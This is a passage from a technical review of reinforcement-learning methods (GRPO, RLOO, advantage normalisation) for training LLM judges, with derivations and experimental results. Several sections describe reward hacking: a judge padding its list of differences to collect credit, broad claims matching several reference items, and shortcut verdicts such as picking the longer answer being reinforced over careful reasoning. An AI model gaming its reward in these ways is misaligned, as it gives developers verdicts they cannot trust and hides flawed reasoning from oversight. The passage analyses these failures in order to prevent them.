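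The RightDiff experiments also show which rules keep the judge from gaming the reward. The checker reads only as many of the judge's claims as the reference contains, and each claim can match only one reference item. Without the limit on claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3. Without one-to-one matching, broad statements received credit for several items at once, and spurious correctness on the main test rose from 5.1% to 9.4%.

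Multiplying the verdict reward by a graded rationale score also lets GRPO use groups whose rollouts all reach the right verdict. These groups give no training signal under a verdict-only reward, but the graded score can still favour the rollouts with better reasons. In the RightDiff experiments, multiplying also worked better than adding the two rewards, since a judge with added rewards still receives some reward for plausible commentary on a wrong verdict. But STEP-GRM adds its rewards and averages 81.5 on the same two benchmarks, slightly above RightDiff's 81.1. The choice between adding and multiplying probably matters less than what the checker evaluates.

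Both papers may overstate the damage from verdict-only training. Their reinforcement learning used only pairs that the fine-tuned judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. A judge flipping a coin would land in that range 93% of the time, so the filter keeps nearly all the pairs on which the judge is guessing. These pairs are useful because their groups contain both right and wrong verdicts, but they are also the pairs where a verdict reward is least informative about the reasoning. They would make up a smaller share of an unfiltered pool.

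Policies trained with direct preference optimisation on the two judges' preferences scored about the same, averaging 48.8 for STEP-GRM and 48.7 for RightDiff on the same chat benchmarks. The best policies trained with other reward models averaged 47.1. Neither comparison includes a policy trained with the verdict-only version of the same judge, so neither can separate the effect of supervising the rationale from that of the data and the judging format.

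## Theory: what centring and scaling do to an imperfect reward

Rewarding the rationale gives a verdict that is correct by luck a lower reward than one reached by sound reasoning. Advantage scaling leaves the rewards unchanged and alters only the weights computed from them. Fairly simple algebra shows how far this can correct for an imperfect reward.

### One factor for the whole group

Leave aside clipping, the KL penalty and the averaging over tokens, and let $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ be the direction in weight space that makes rollout $o_i$ more likely. The update from one prompt is then

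$$g_q = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i s_i$$

If a method multiplies every advantage in the group by the same positive number $c_q$, the update becomes $c_q g_q$, which changes its length but not its direction. The signs of the advantages and the order of the rollouts also stay the same. Over a batch of prompts, the total update is $\sum_q c_q g_q$, so the factors determine how much weight each prompt gets.

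GRPO applies such a factor when it divides by the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a share $p$ of successes, the factor is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so groups with mostly successes or mostly failures get more weight than evenly split ones.

Subtracting a baseline has a different effect. If the baseline $b$ does not depend on the rollout, its average contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,s] = b\sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

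So a baseline can move individual advantages across zero and make the update much less noisy without changing its average direction. The group mean depends slightly on each rollout because it includes that rollout's own reward, but this is harmless because it only rescales the centred rewards. RLOO, which subtracts the mean of the *other* rewards, gives GRPO's centred rewards multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, or 8/7 in a group of eight.

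Centring removes any judge error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, but it leaves errors that differ between answers.

### Four kinds of change

The table sorts advantage-scaling methods by what they can change. Its last column refers to a judge in training that can reach a verdict either by a shortcut that is right 90% of the time or by careful reasoning that is right 80% of the time.

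| What changes | Examples | Effect on the shortcut's 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a whole group | dividing by the standard deviation; dropping prompts with nearly equal rewards | keeps its direction |
| Baseline, and so the sign | a fixed pass mark instead of the group mean | none, although both averages shift |
| Weight of single rollouts | dropping rollouts with small advantages; averaging over length | can reverse it, if the weights track soundness |
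| Comparison group | a separate baseline for each strategy | can remove it |

The classes overlap. *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) samples rollouts under several strategies chosen in advance and adjusts the baseline by an offset for each subgroup, so it changes both the baseline and the comparison group. EIS-GRPO, a method for training judges, also changes the comparison group.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey, sorts methods differently. It separates the "trajectory side", which covers the rollouts that enter an update and how much each one counts, from the "reward side", which covers rewards and the advantages computed from them. This helps locate where in the pipeline a method intervenes, but it puts dropping a prompt and rescaling its advantages on different sides, although dropping a prompt is equivalent to multiplying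 its advantages by zero. For an imperfect reward, it matters more whether a method can treat two rollouts in the same group differently.

GRPO itself already does so through length. It averages over tokens, which gives each token of a rollout a weight of $1/T_i$, so a correct verdict after 100 tokens reinforces each of its tokens five times as strongly as one after 500. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that this matters most where rollouts begin with the same words. The positive and negative advantages on an opening shared by the whole group would cancel if the weights were equal, but length weights leave a remainder that favours short correct outputs and long incorrect ones. These weights have no particular connection to soundness.

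### A shortcut against careful reasoning

Suppose that half of the judge's rollouts use the shortcut and half reason carefully, and that the two success rates hold on every pair of answers. The average reward is 0.85 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15} \approx 0.357$. A correct verdict gets an advantage of about +0.42 and a wrong one about −2.38. The averages for the two strategies are

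$$\text{shortcut: } 0.9(0.42) - 0.1(2.38) \approx +0.14$$

$$\text{careful: } 0.8(0.42) - 0.2(2.38) \approx -0.14$$

Training moves the judge towards the shortcut. Without division by the standard deviation, the average advantages are +0.05 for shortcut rollouts and −0.05 for careful ones, so the direction is the same. Scaling by any other positive factor computed from the group's rewards would also preserve the direction, because the factor is constant among groups with the same number of correct verdicts, and in those groups a shortcut rollout is always more likely to be correct than a careful one.

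Changing the baseline doesn't favour careful reasoning either. If the algorithm subtracts 0.95 instead of the group mean, the averages before scaling are −0.05 for the shortcut and −0.15 for careful reasoning, so careful reasoning is still penalised more. Giving each strategy its own baseline brings both averages to zero, which stops the drift towards the shortcut but doesn't reward careful reasoning. A method that reweights single rollouts would have to cut the advantages of successful shortcut rollouts by about three quarters to favour careful reasoning. It would also have to identify those rollouts, and the verdict reward doesn't contain the information needed to do that.

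Random guessing is a milder problem than the shortcut, as it was for the judge that reasoned soundly in 30% of its rollouts. If guesses replace the shortcut here, careful reasoning gets an average advantage of +0.31 and guessing gets −0.31.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a general version of this contrast for noisy rewards of 0 and 1. Its model has only good and bad rollouts, with a share $x$ of bad ones that changes as

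$$\dot{x} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(x)}\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

Here $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $J$ is the rate at which good rollouts earn the reward minus the rate at which bad ones do. The share of bad rollouts shrinks towards zero when $J$ is positive and grows towards one when $J$ is negative. The standard deviation is always positive, so it affects only the speed. In the two examples above, with careful reasoning as the good kind of rollout, $J$ is $0.8 - 0.5 = +0.3$ against guessing and $0.8 - 0.9 = -0.1$ against the shortcut.

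An important exception arises because real shortcuts rarely have the same success rate on every pair. For example, all rollouts that pick the longer answer give the same verdict on a given pair. Suppose these rollouts are correct on 90% of pairs and wrong on the other 10%, while careful rollouts are correct 80% of the time on both kinds. In large groups, the shortcut leads by 0.2 on the first kind of pair and trails by 0.8 on the second. Weighted by how common the pairs are, these gaps are 0.18 in the shortcut's favour and 0.08 against it.

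Now the group factor matters, because it sets the weight of the pairs that expose the shortcut. Dividing by the standard deviations, 0.30 and 0.49, favours the shortcut more strongly, with totals of 0.60 for it and 0.16 against. Multiplying the centred rewards by the group's variance gives 0.016 for the shortcut and 0.019 against, which narrowly favours careful reasoning. This is a helpful side effect rather than a real correction, because the same weighting also favours mislabelled pairs on which the shortcut matches the wrong label.

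### How normalisation amplifies noise

Suppose a judge scores two groups of four rollouts, giving 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80 in the first and 0.5, 1.0, 0.0 and 0.5 in the second. The standard deviations are about 0.007 and 0.354, but both groups get the same normalised advantages: 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. If the judge's scores vary randomly by 0.01, the differences in the first group may be only noise, yet they count as much as those in the second.

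To see this in general, split the reward into the average score that the judge would give a rollout, $\mu$, and a random error $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$. If the average scores have variance $V$ across the rollouts for a prompt, then the total reward variance is

$$RV = V + \sigma^2$$

Normalised advantages always have a variance of 1, of which noise makes up $\sigma^2/(V+\sigma^2)$. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.05$, noise accounts for 6% of the variance on a prompt where the responses' average scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{V} = 0.20$, and 96% on a prompt where that standard deviation is 0.01. With centring alone, the noise would have the same absolute size on both prompts, but normalisation makes its variance 16 times as large on the second.

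Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, turn this into a bound on the error of the update. Let $\hat{g}$ be the update estimated from $G$ rollouts with normalised advantages, and $g$ its true average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{g}-g\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{RV}\cdot\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2$$

The proof assumes that the rollouts are independent, and that the judge's random error has mean zero for every rollout and the same variance across all rollouts for a prompt. It also uses the exact mean and standard deviation of the rewards, whereas GRPO estimates them from a small group.

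The bound cannot grow without limit as the reward variance shrinks, because $RV$ includes the noise and never falls below $\sigma^2$, so the ratio is at most 1. The bound also covers only random error, so a judge's consistent preference for long answers counts as signal. If a judge always gives the same text the same score, $\sigma = 0$ and the bound is zero, however wrong the scores are.

Normalisation multiplies the signal and noise on any one prompt by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The damage occurs when the algorithm combines prompts and gives the noisy ones too much weight. A possible remedy is to drop prompts whose responses all receive similar rewards. The filter in *RAGEN-2* ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. It improved performance on planning, maths, web navigation and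 coding tasks.

In the same experiments, Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The part of the gradient due to rewards grew steadily with variance, while the part due to the KL penalty and a term that encourages varied outputs stayed flat, so these other terms made up more of the update on low-variance prompts. The researchers connect this to "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning still looks varied but no longer depends on the prompt.

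Reward variance is a less reliable guide when the rewards are a judge's scores. Variance is high when answers differ in quality, but noise from an erratic judge can also raise it, as the paper acknowledges. A single score per answer is not enough for a filter to distinguish the two causes.

Rewards of 0 and 1 have their own version of the problem. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that with $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ incorrect rollouts, each correct one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, so a rare success gets a large advantage even if it came from luck. For judges, wrong labels make this worse. If a pair is mislabelled and seven of eight rollouts give the right verdict, the one that matches the wrong label gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for a success in an evenly split group. With centring alone, its advantage would be 1.75 times that of a success in an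 evenly split group, instead of 2.65 times.

### How often a noisy judge gets the sign right

A noisy score can also put an answer on the wrong side of the group mean, so that training discourages a good answer or encourages a bad one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often this happens. Suppose the judge's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Subtracting the group mean leaves an error with variance $\sigma^2(1-1/G)$, slightly smaller because the mean contains part of the same error. For an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's average, the probability of the correct sign is

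$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of true quality within the group divided by $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight, an SNR of 1 gives the correct sign 86% of the time and an SNR of 0.25 gives it 70% of the time. These are optimistic figures, since most answers lie closer to the average than one standard deviation. At half a standard deviation, even an SNR of 1 gives only 70%.

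The standard deviation of the rewards does not appear in the formula, because dividing by a positive number can't change a sign. Larger groups don't improve the odds for a single answer either. With an SNR of 1, the probability falls slightly towards 84% as the group grows, although a larger group still averages out more noise in the overall update.

Zheng and colleagues also measured the noise, using 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. They made 55 variants of each plan by reordering, reformatting or paraphrasing it without changing the content, and three current models scored the variants from 1 to 10. For medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers, the variance across variants averaged 1.10, compared with 0.42 when a judge scored the identical text again. Presentation alone therefore moved scores by about one point. If the true quality of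 the plans in a training group also varied by about one point, roughly 15% of plans one standard deviation from the average would get an advantage with the wrong sign.

Averaging several scores works best when their errors are independent. Four such scores would raise an SNR of 0.25 to 1. Scoring the same text repeatedly doesn't always produce independent errors. Gemini-3-Flash, run without random sampling, gave identical scores to identical texts, while its scores for reworded eight-person plans of medium or high quality had a variance of about 1.5. Rescoring the same text would therefore not reduce this error. Averaging across rewordings would, but it wouldn't remove a bias that all versions share.

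Part of the noise came from the judge changing how much weight it gave each traveller. For one plan, it shifted weight from three satisfied travellers to two dissatisfied ones, which lowered the score by 0.69 points even though the plan had not changed. Zheng and colleagues fix the weights before scoring begins. This improves the reward itself, whereas rescaling the advantages would have kept the sign errors.

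### Failed answers with positive advantages

An answer can also get a positive advantage when the judge correctly scores it as a failure. Take a judge that scores answers from −1 to 1, with 0 as the pass mark. If four answers to a hard question score −0.9, −0.8, −0.9 and −0.4, their mean is −0.75, and the last answer gets a normalised advantage of +1.70. *CoRPO* (2025) gives the condition for this: the failed answer's reward $r_f$ must lie above the group mean but below the pass mark,

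$$\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G) < r_f < 0$$

This is common early in training and on difficult tasks, where most answers fail. It cannot happen when rewards take only two values, because the lower value can never exceed the mean. The problem therefore arises with partial credit, and language models that score verifiable tasks are a typical source, according to the paper.

*CoRPO* argues that a failed answer should never receive a positive signal, and reports that adding a bias towards correctness improves generalisation. The baseline calculation above suggests that the issue is less clear-cut, because replacing the group mean with a fixed pass mark does not change the update averaged over all possible rollouts. The updates do differ for a small sample, such as a group of four failed answers. Using the group mean moves probability from the worse failures to the best one. Using the pass mark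 lowers the probability of all four and shifts it to answers that the policy did not sample, which may be better or worse.

The better choice depends on what the partial credit measures. If −0.4 means the answer got halfway to a solution, reinforcing it is a sensible way to make progress on a hard problem. If the judge gave −0.4 for confident prose around a wrong result, centring on the group mean trains the policy to write confident prose.

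### The case for normalisation

Despite these problems, the best argument for GRPO's division by the standard deviation is that it speeds up convergence. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, relate the variance of a prompt's rewards to the curvature of the training objective. Where rewards vary little, the objective is flatter, so the algorithm can safely take a larger step. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the step automatically, much as an adaptive optimiser does. They prove that under mild conditions GRPO converges faster than the same method without normalisation, with a gain that depends on the average standard deviation of rewards within prompts.

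Ge and Liang checked the link between curvature and variance on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of maths problems with known answers. With 7-billion-parameter models, the normalisation schemes gave statistically indistinguishable results. Ge and Liang expected this, since the theory predicts gains only when prompts differ enough.

Their result and the noise bound are compatible. When a program checks a maths answer, almost all the variance in rewards is signal, and a prompt that the policy solves once in eight attempts deserves extra weight. When a judge scores four nearly identical essays, much of the variance may be noise. The value of faster convergence also depends on how accurate the reward is. In the shortcut example, the policy learns the shortcut sooner.

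### Random outcomes

Dividing by the standard deviation can do more than reweight prompts when the correct answer is random, as preference labels often are because annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A, and a judge has to state the probability that an annotator prefers A. Each training group uses one annotator's label, and each rollout's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that label. The average reward is highest when the judge states 0.7.

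Say half the rollouts state 0.7 and half state 0.9. When the label is A, 0.9 earns 0.25 more than 0.7. When the label is B, it earns 1.10 less. On average, 0.9 does worse:

$$0.7(0.25) - 0.3(1.10) \approx -0.15$$

But after normalisation both gaps are the same size. The 0.9 rollouts get +1 when the label is A and −1 when it is B, for an average of $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, so training now favours the overconfident prediction. The factor still preserves the order of the rollouts within any one group, but across groups for the same prompt it is smaller exactly when the prediction turns out to be a heavily penalised mistake.

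Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive this bias in general. If $p$ is the true probability of outcome 1, the expected advantage of predicting $\hat{p}$ is approximately

$$p\,\frac{r(\hat{p},1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{r(\hat{p},0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards when the outcome is 1, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the same for outcome 0. As predictions gather above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ grows larger than $\sigma_1$, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The judge becomes more confident, the two values move further apart, and the bias gets stronger.

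Two experiments tested this. The first used artificial questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own random rate of positive answers, and a minimal model that chose one of 99 probabilities. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a measured cell trait, using data from a large CRISPR experiment. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

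| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, CRISPR data | Accuracy, CRISPR data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, GRPO predicted the lowest available probability for categories whose true probability was below 0.5 and the highest for those above, with or without clipping. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because predictions of 0.99 and 0.7 fall on the same side of 0.5. The CRISPR comparison slightly disadvantages GRPO, because Bereket and Leskovec used the checkpoint that suited the other methods. GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier, so stopping sooner would probably have reduced its error.

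The finding applies to judges that state a probability or a confidence, but not when the reward is simply 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. If a share $k$ of the rollouts choose A, the standard deviation of that reward is $\sqrt{k(1-k)}$ for either label, so normalisation scales the advantages by the same factor in both cases.

### What the optimiser cancels

Some changes of scale never reach the model. AdamW, the usual optimiser for this kind of training, keeps a running average $\hat{m}$ of each weight's gradient and another, $\hat{v}$, of its square. Apart from a separate term that shrinks the weights, each update is the learning rate $\xi$ multiplied by

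$$\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}+\epsilon}$$

Multiplying all rewards by a constant $\phi$ also multiplies the centred advantages, and so the gradients, by $\phi$. Both $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ scale by the same factor, which cancels in Adam's update. Fontana and colleagues prove that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 therefore produce the same training as rewards of 0, 50 and 100, provided there is no KL penalty and the small constant $\epsilon$ is negligible. The second condition is less certain in code that sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-8}$.

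With a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty's coefficient by ten. An experiment that removes the division by the standard deviation therefore also changes the balance between reward and penalty, which alone may keep the policy closer to its starting point or let it drift further away. A fair comparison would require retuning the coefficient.

AdamW cancels only a scaling factor common to all prompts. If normalisation multiplies one prompt's advantages by 2 and another's by 3, AdamW can cancel the overall increase, but the second prompt's weight relative to the first still grows by a factor of 1.5. The noise problem comes from these relative weights, so AdamW does not solve it.

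### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

So far, each rollout's reward has depended only on that rollout. This changes when a judge compares the answers in a group and rewards each by its share of wins, or when a developer adds a bonus for answers that differ from the rest. Each rollout then affects the others' rewards, so the group mean is no longer a neutral baseline.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what training optimises in this case. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that answer $y$ can expect for itself and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total reward that the other answers can expect when $y$ is in the group. With advantages that are only centred, the expected update is proportional to

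$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y))\,s(y)\big], \qquad \alpha = -\frac{1}{G-1}$$

Raising the group's total reward would require $\alpha = +1$, and using no baseline gives $\alpha = 0$. GRPO's $\alpha$ is negative, so an answer gains when the other answers' rewards fall, as in a tournament.

The effect is easiest to see with two rollouts and a bonus $\lambda d$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The rewards are $q_1 + \lambda d$ and $q_2 + \lambda d$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the quality scores. Each advantage depends only on the difference between the rewards, so the bonus cancels. Larger groups keep some of the bonus's intended weight, but always less than half. The fraction is one third with four rollouts and three sevenths with eight.

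Gao, Shi and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3.5-9B. In one experiment, the model answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country and was rewarded for matching the real distribution of answers. With two rollouts per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Dividing by the standard deviation gave an error of 0.51. With eight rollouts, GRPO's error was 0.18. The researchers' corrected version, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's mean reward. Its error was 0.08 with both two and eight rollouts.

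On open-ended prompts, the reward was a quality score multiplied by a diversity bonus. With two rollouts, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers among ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while the quality of the first sample rose from 7.58 to 9.04 on the benchmark's scale. Team-GRPO kept 4.56 distinct answers with a first-sample quality of 8.51, so GRPO looked better on single-answer quality alone. Increasing the diversity bonus made GRPO lose diversity faster.

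When each answer's reward is its share of wins against the others in its group, the rewards always add up to the same total. The group's average reward therefore cannot rise however much the policy improves, so the reward curve cannot be used to measure progress. The updates still push the policy towards answers that beat its current ones, and GRPO slightly strengthens this push, by a factor of $G/(G-1)$. That may be what the developer wants, provided the judge is sound. If the judge's preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy can keep changing without improving by any fixed standard.

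Multiplying the coefficient of a simple diversity bonus by 3 with four rollouts, or by 7/3 with eight, restores the intended update. No coefficient works with two rollouts, and none fully repairs a reward that multiplies quality by diversity. Team-GRPO handles both cases, and it needs no extra model calls for rewards built from pairwise comparisons. If a judge scores the whole set, Team-GRPO needs it to score the set again with each answer left out, which adds one judge call per rollout.

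## Experiments that change the advantages when training a judge

Developers have changed a judge's advantages because training collapsed, because verdicts depended on the order of the answers, or because they wanted to combine several rewards, but rarely to reward sounder reasoning. The changes usually made verdicts more accurate. However, these experiments mostly measured verdicts, and the audits of trained judges found that rationales can get worse while accuracy rises.

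### Extreme advantages in a batch

In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that compares two answers to a question about an image. They first tried Reinforce++, a variant of PPO that normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of over the rollouts for one prompt. Training collapsed at about step 150, when the loss became undefined and the model began to write garbled text up to the length limit.

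One cause was the normalisation. Late in training, most verdicts in a batch are right. If 255 rollouts earn 1 and a single one earns 0, the standard deviation is only 0.062, so the failure gets an advantage of about −16 and each success about +0.06. StableReinforce, the modified algorithm, sets any normalised advantage $A$ beyond three standard deviations to zero:

$$\hat{A} = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } |A| \le 3 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

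With two reward values, this rule zeroes the advantages of either all the failures in a batch or none of them, rather than just rare outliers. If a share $p$ of the batch succeeds, every failure has the same advantage, $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which falls below −3 once $p$ exceeds 0.9. At 89% accuracy each wrong verdict gets −2.84, and at 91% they all get zero. Above 90% accuracy, the judge therefore learns only from its successes, including the spurious ones.

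The filter has no effect in GRPO with groups of ten or fewer, because no value in a group that small can lie more than three standard deviations from the group's mean. The problem the filter solves therefore comes from normalising over a large batch.

The other cause was the probability ratio $\rho$ between the current judge and the version that wrote the rollout. If a token with a negative advantage has become more likely, the ordinary clip doesn't apply and nothing limits the loss. In one example from the paper, a token's log-probability rises from −10 to −0.1, which gives a ratio of about 19,930 and, with an advantage of −1, a loss of the same size. StableReinforce limits the logarithm of the ratio before exponentiating it, which keeps the ratio between 0.001 and 1,000. This stabilises training without changing the advantages. The paper's pseudocode follows the style of PyTorch, where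 a value outside such limits passes on no gradient, so the token drops out of the update.

The third change is to the reward. Zhang and colleagues noticed rationales that favoured one answer and ended with a verdict for the other. They had a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, check whether the two agreed, and used the reward

$$R = V(1 + 0.5\,C) + 0.5\,F$$

where $V$ is 1 for the labelled verdict, $C$ is 1 if the rationale supports the verdict, and $F$ is 1 for the right format. Consistency counts only when the verdict is right, so the judge can't earn it by arguing coherently for the wrong answer. A spurious success still earns the full 2.0 if its unsound rationale points to the labelled answer.

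With this reward, the filter can leave a minor error penalised but not a more serious one. Suppose a batch has 256 well-formatted rollouts, of which 240 earn 2.0, eight earn 1.5 for the right verdict with a contradictory rationale, and eight earn 0.5 for the wrong verdict. Before filtering, the contradictory rollouts have advantages of −1.6 and the wrong ones −5.3. The filter then removes the wrong ones, so training discourages right verdicts with contradictory rationales but not wrong verdicts.

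The next table shows percentage accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a set of preference pairs for judges of image tasks. All rows start from the same 200,000 preference pairs.

| Training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.9 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| StableReinforce | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 |
| without the advantage filter | 63.4 | 77.5 | 62.4 | 69.0 |
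| without the ratio limit | 62.1 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| Reinforce++ | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |

Removing the filter lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the ratio limit lowered it by 4.6. Either component alone was enough to prevent the collapse. Most of the loss was on hallucination pairs, where both versions fell by about eight points. Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figure for the consistency reward. They write that without it, the judges hallucinated too much for the results to be stable.

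The experiment therefore shows an effect on stability and verdict accuracy, but does not show whether the rationales are sound. That question matters more because reinforcement learning used only pairs on which GPT-4o's first attempt had failed to match the label. These pairs are harder, but probably also include a higher share of wrong labels. The filter prevents a very large penalty both when the judge rightly disagrees with a wrong label and when the judge is mistaken.

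### Two answer orders as one starting point

Position bias is a clearer target because researchers can detect it without knowing which answer is better. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) compared 11 judges on four benchmarks and found that swapping the order of the answers changed their verdicts more often on reasoning tasks. Ordinary GRPO can train on both orders, but it treats them as unrelated prompts.

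Their algorithm, EIS-GRPO (the first three letters stand for "equivalent initial state"), puts the two orders into one group of 32 rollouts, with 16 from each. The advantage of rollout $i$ in order $\ell$ is the sum of a pooled term and a within-order term:

$$A_{i,\ell} = \frac{R_{i,\ell} - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)} + \frac{R_{i,\ell} - \mathrm{mean}(R_\ell)}{\mathrm{std}(R_\ell)}$$

Here $R$ stands for all 32 rewards and $R_\ell$ for the 16 from the same order. In the paper's worked example, the judge does well in one order and badly in the other:

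| Rollouts | Reward | Pooled term | Within-order term | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good order, 12 | 1.5 | +1.044 | +0.577 | +1.621 |
| Good order, 4 | 1.0 | +0.285 | −1.732 | −1.447 |
| Bad order, 4 | 1.0 | +0.285 | +1.732 | +2.017 |
| Bad order, 12 | 0.0 | −1.234 | −0.577 | −1.811 |

A reward of 1.0 is the worst result in one order and the best in the other, so training discourages it in the first and strongly encourages it in the second. (The paper prints 1.732 for the pooled term in the third row, but its own total of 2.017 requires 0.285.)

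These rewards can't occur in the actual experiments, where a right verdict earns 1 and the format adds or subtracts 0.5. A more realistic case is a judge that favours whichever answer comes first. Such a judge might be right in 12 of 16 rollouts when the better answer comes first and in 4 of 16 when it comes second, always with the right format. Right verdicts then get an advantage of +1.58 when the better answer comes first and +2.73 when it comes second, so those that go against the bias count for more. Wrong verdicts get −2.73 and −1.58 respectively.

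Subtracting a pooled mean instead of each order's own mean leaves the average direction of the update within each order unchanged, so the pooled term mostly changes how much weight each pair gets and how noisy the update is. This supports a weaker claim than that of Xu and colleagues, who say the pooled term trains the judge to treat the two orders as equivalent.

In finite groups, though, the pooled term can supply a signal that ordinary GRPO lacks. If the judge always picks the first answer, all 16 rollouts are right in one order and all 16 are wrong in the other. Rewards don't vary within either order, so the within-order terms are zero, but the pooled term still gives +1 to the right verdicts and −1 to the wrong ones. Making the wrong verdicts less likely helps here because the only alternative is the right verdict.

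The experiments started from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, and used about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to maths and reading-comprehension questions. Xu and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. This mixes accuracy with consistency, but the two are easy to separate. A judge that changes its verdict when the answers swap is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average accuracy in a single order is

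$$\text{right in both orders} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{share of consistent verdicts})$$

provided that every output contains a readable verdict. The table adds this figure to the published ones for JudgeBench and for ReasoningJudgeBench (RJB), a new benchmark of 1,483 pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Training | JudgeBench: right in both | Consistent | Single order | RJB: right in both | Consistent | Single order |
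|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 68.9 | 64.7 | 37.7 | 68.6 | 53.4 |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0 | 73.4 | 65.3 | 41.3 | 75.5 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, both orders, 16 rollouts each | 51.1 | 76.0 | 63.1 | 38.8 | 71.6 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, both orders, 32 rollouts each | 51.7 | 77.7 | 62.9 | 42.0 | 78.0 | 53.0 |
| Pooled term only | 49.1 | 69.4 | 64.4 | 38.0 | 68.6 | 53.7 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 81.1 | 66.3 | 45.0 | 80.5 | 54.8 |

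EIS-GRPO made the judge much more consistent, as intended, but raised the accuracy of single verdicts by only 1.6 points on JudgeBench and 1.4 on ReasoningJudgeBench. The share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders also rose, from 19.7% to 24.3% on JudgeBench and from 30.9% to 35.5% on ReasoningJudgeBench. On net, of the pairs on which the verdict stopped changing with the order, the judge got about five in eight right in both orders and three in eight wrong.

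J1's stricter reward, which required the judge to be right with the answers in both orders, had a similar effect. A consistent judge is still useful as a source of rewards, because arbitrary changes of verdict add noise. But a judge can also be consistent by relying on a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer.

It is also unclear why the sum of the two terms worked so much better than either term alone. The third row of the table is in effect the within-order term alone, with the same number of rollouts and updates as EIS-GRPO. The pooled term alone produced almost no improvement, which Xu and colleagues explain by saying that rare successes in the bad order are reinforced too little when the algorithm compares them with the good order. Chance may also have contributed, since JudgeBench has only 350 pairs and each accuracy figure there has a standard error of about 2.7 points.

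EIS-GRPO's score on ReasoningJudgeBench also varied with group size. It was 40.9% with 16 rollouts in total, 40.7% with 24, 45.0% with 32 and 44.7% with 64. With fewer than 32 rollouts, EIS-GRPO did no better than ordinary GRPO with 32, which suggests that the method needs large groups or that some of the jump between 24 and 32 is due to chance.

Training on reasoning pairs also lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 77.8% on HHH, which tests judgements of helpfulness and safety, although it raised accuracy by 2.7 points on a benchmark of summaries. Xu and colleagues measured verdict accuracy and order bias but did not score the rationales, which became almost 50% longer during training.

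### What the "misalignment weight" measures

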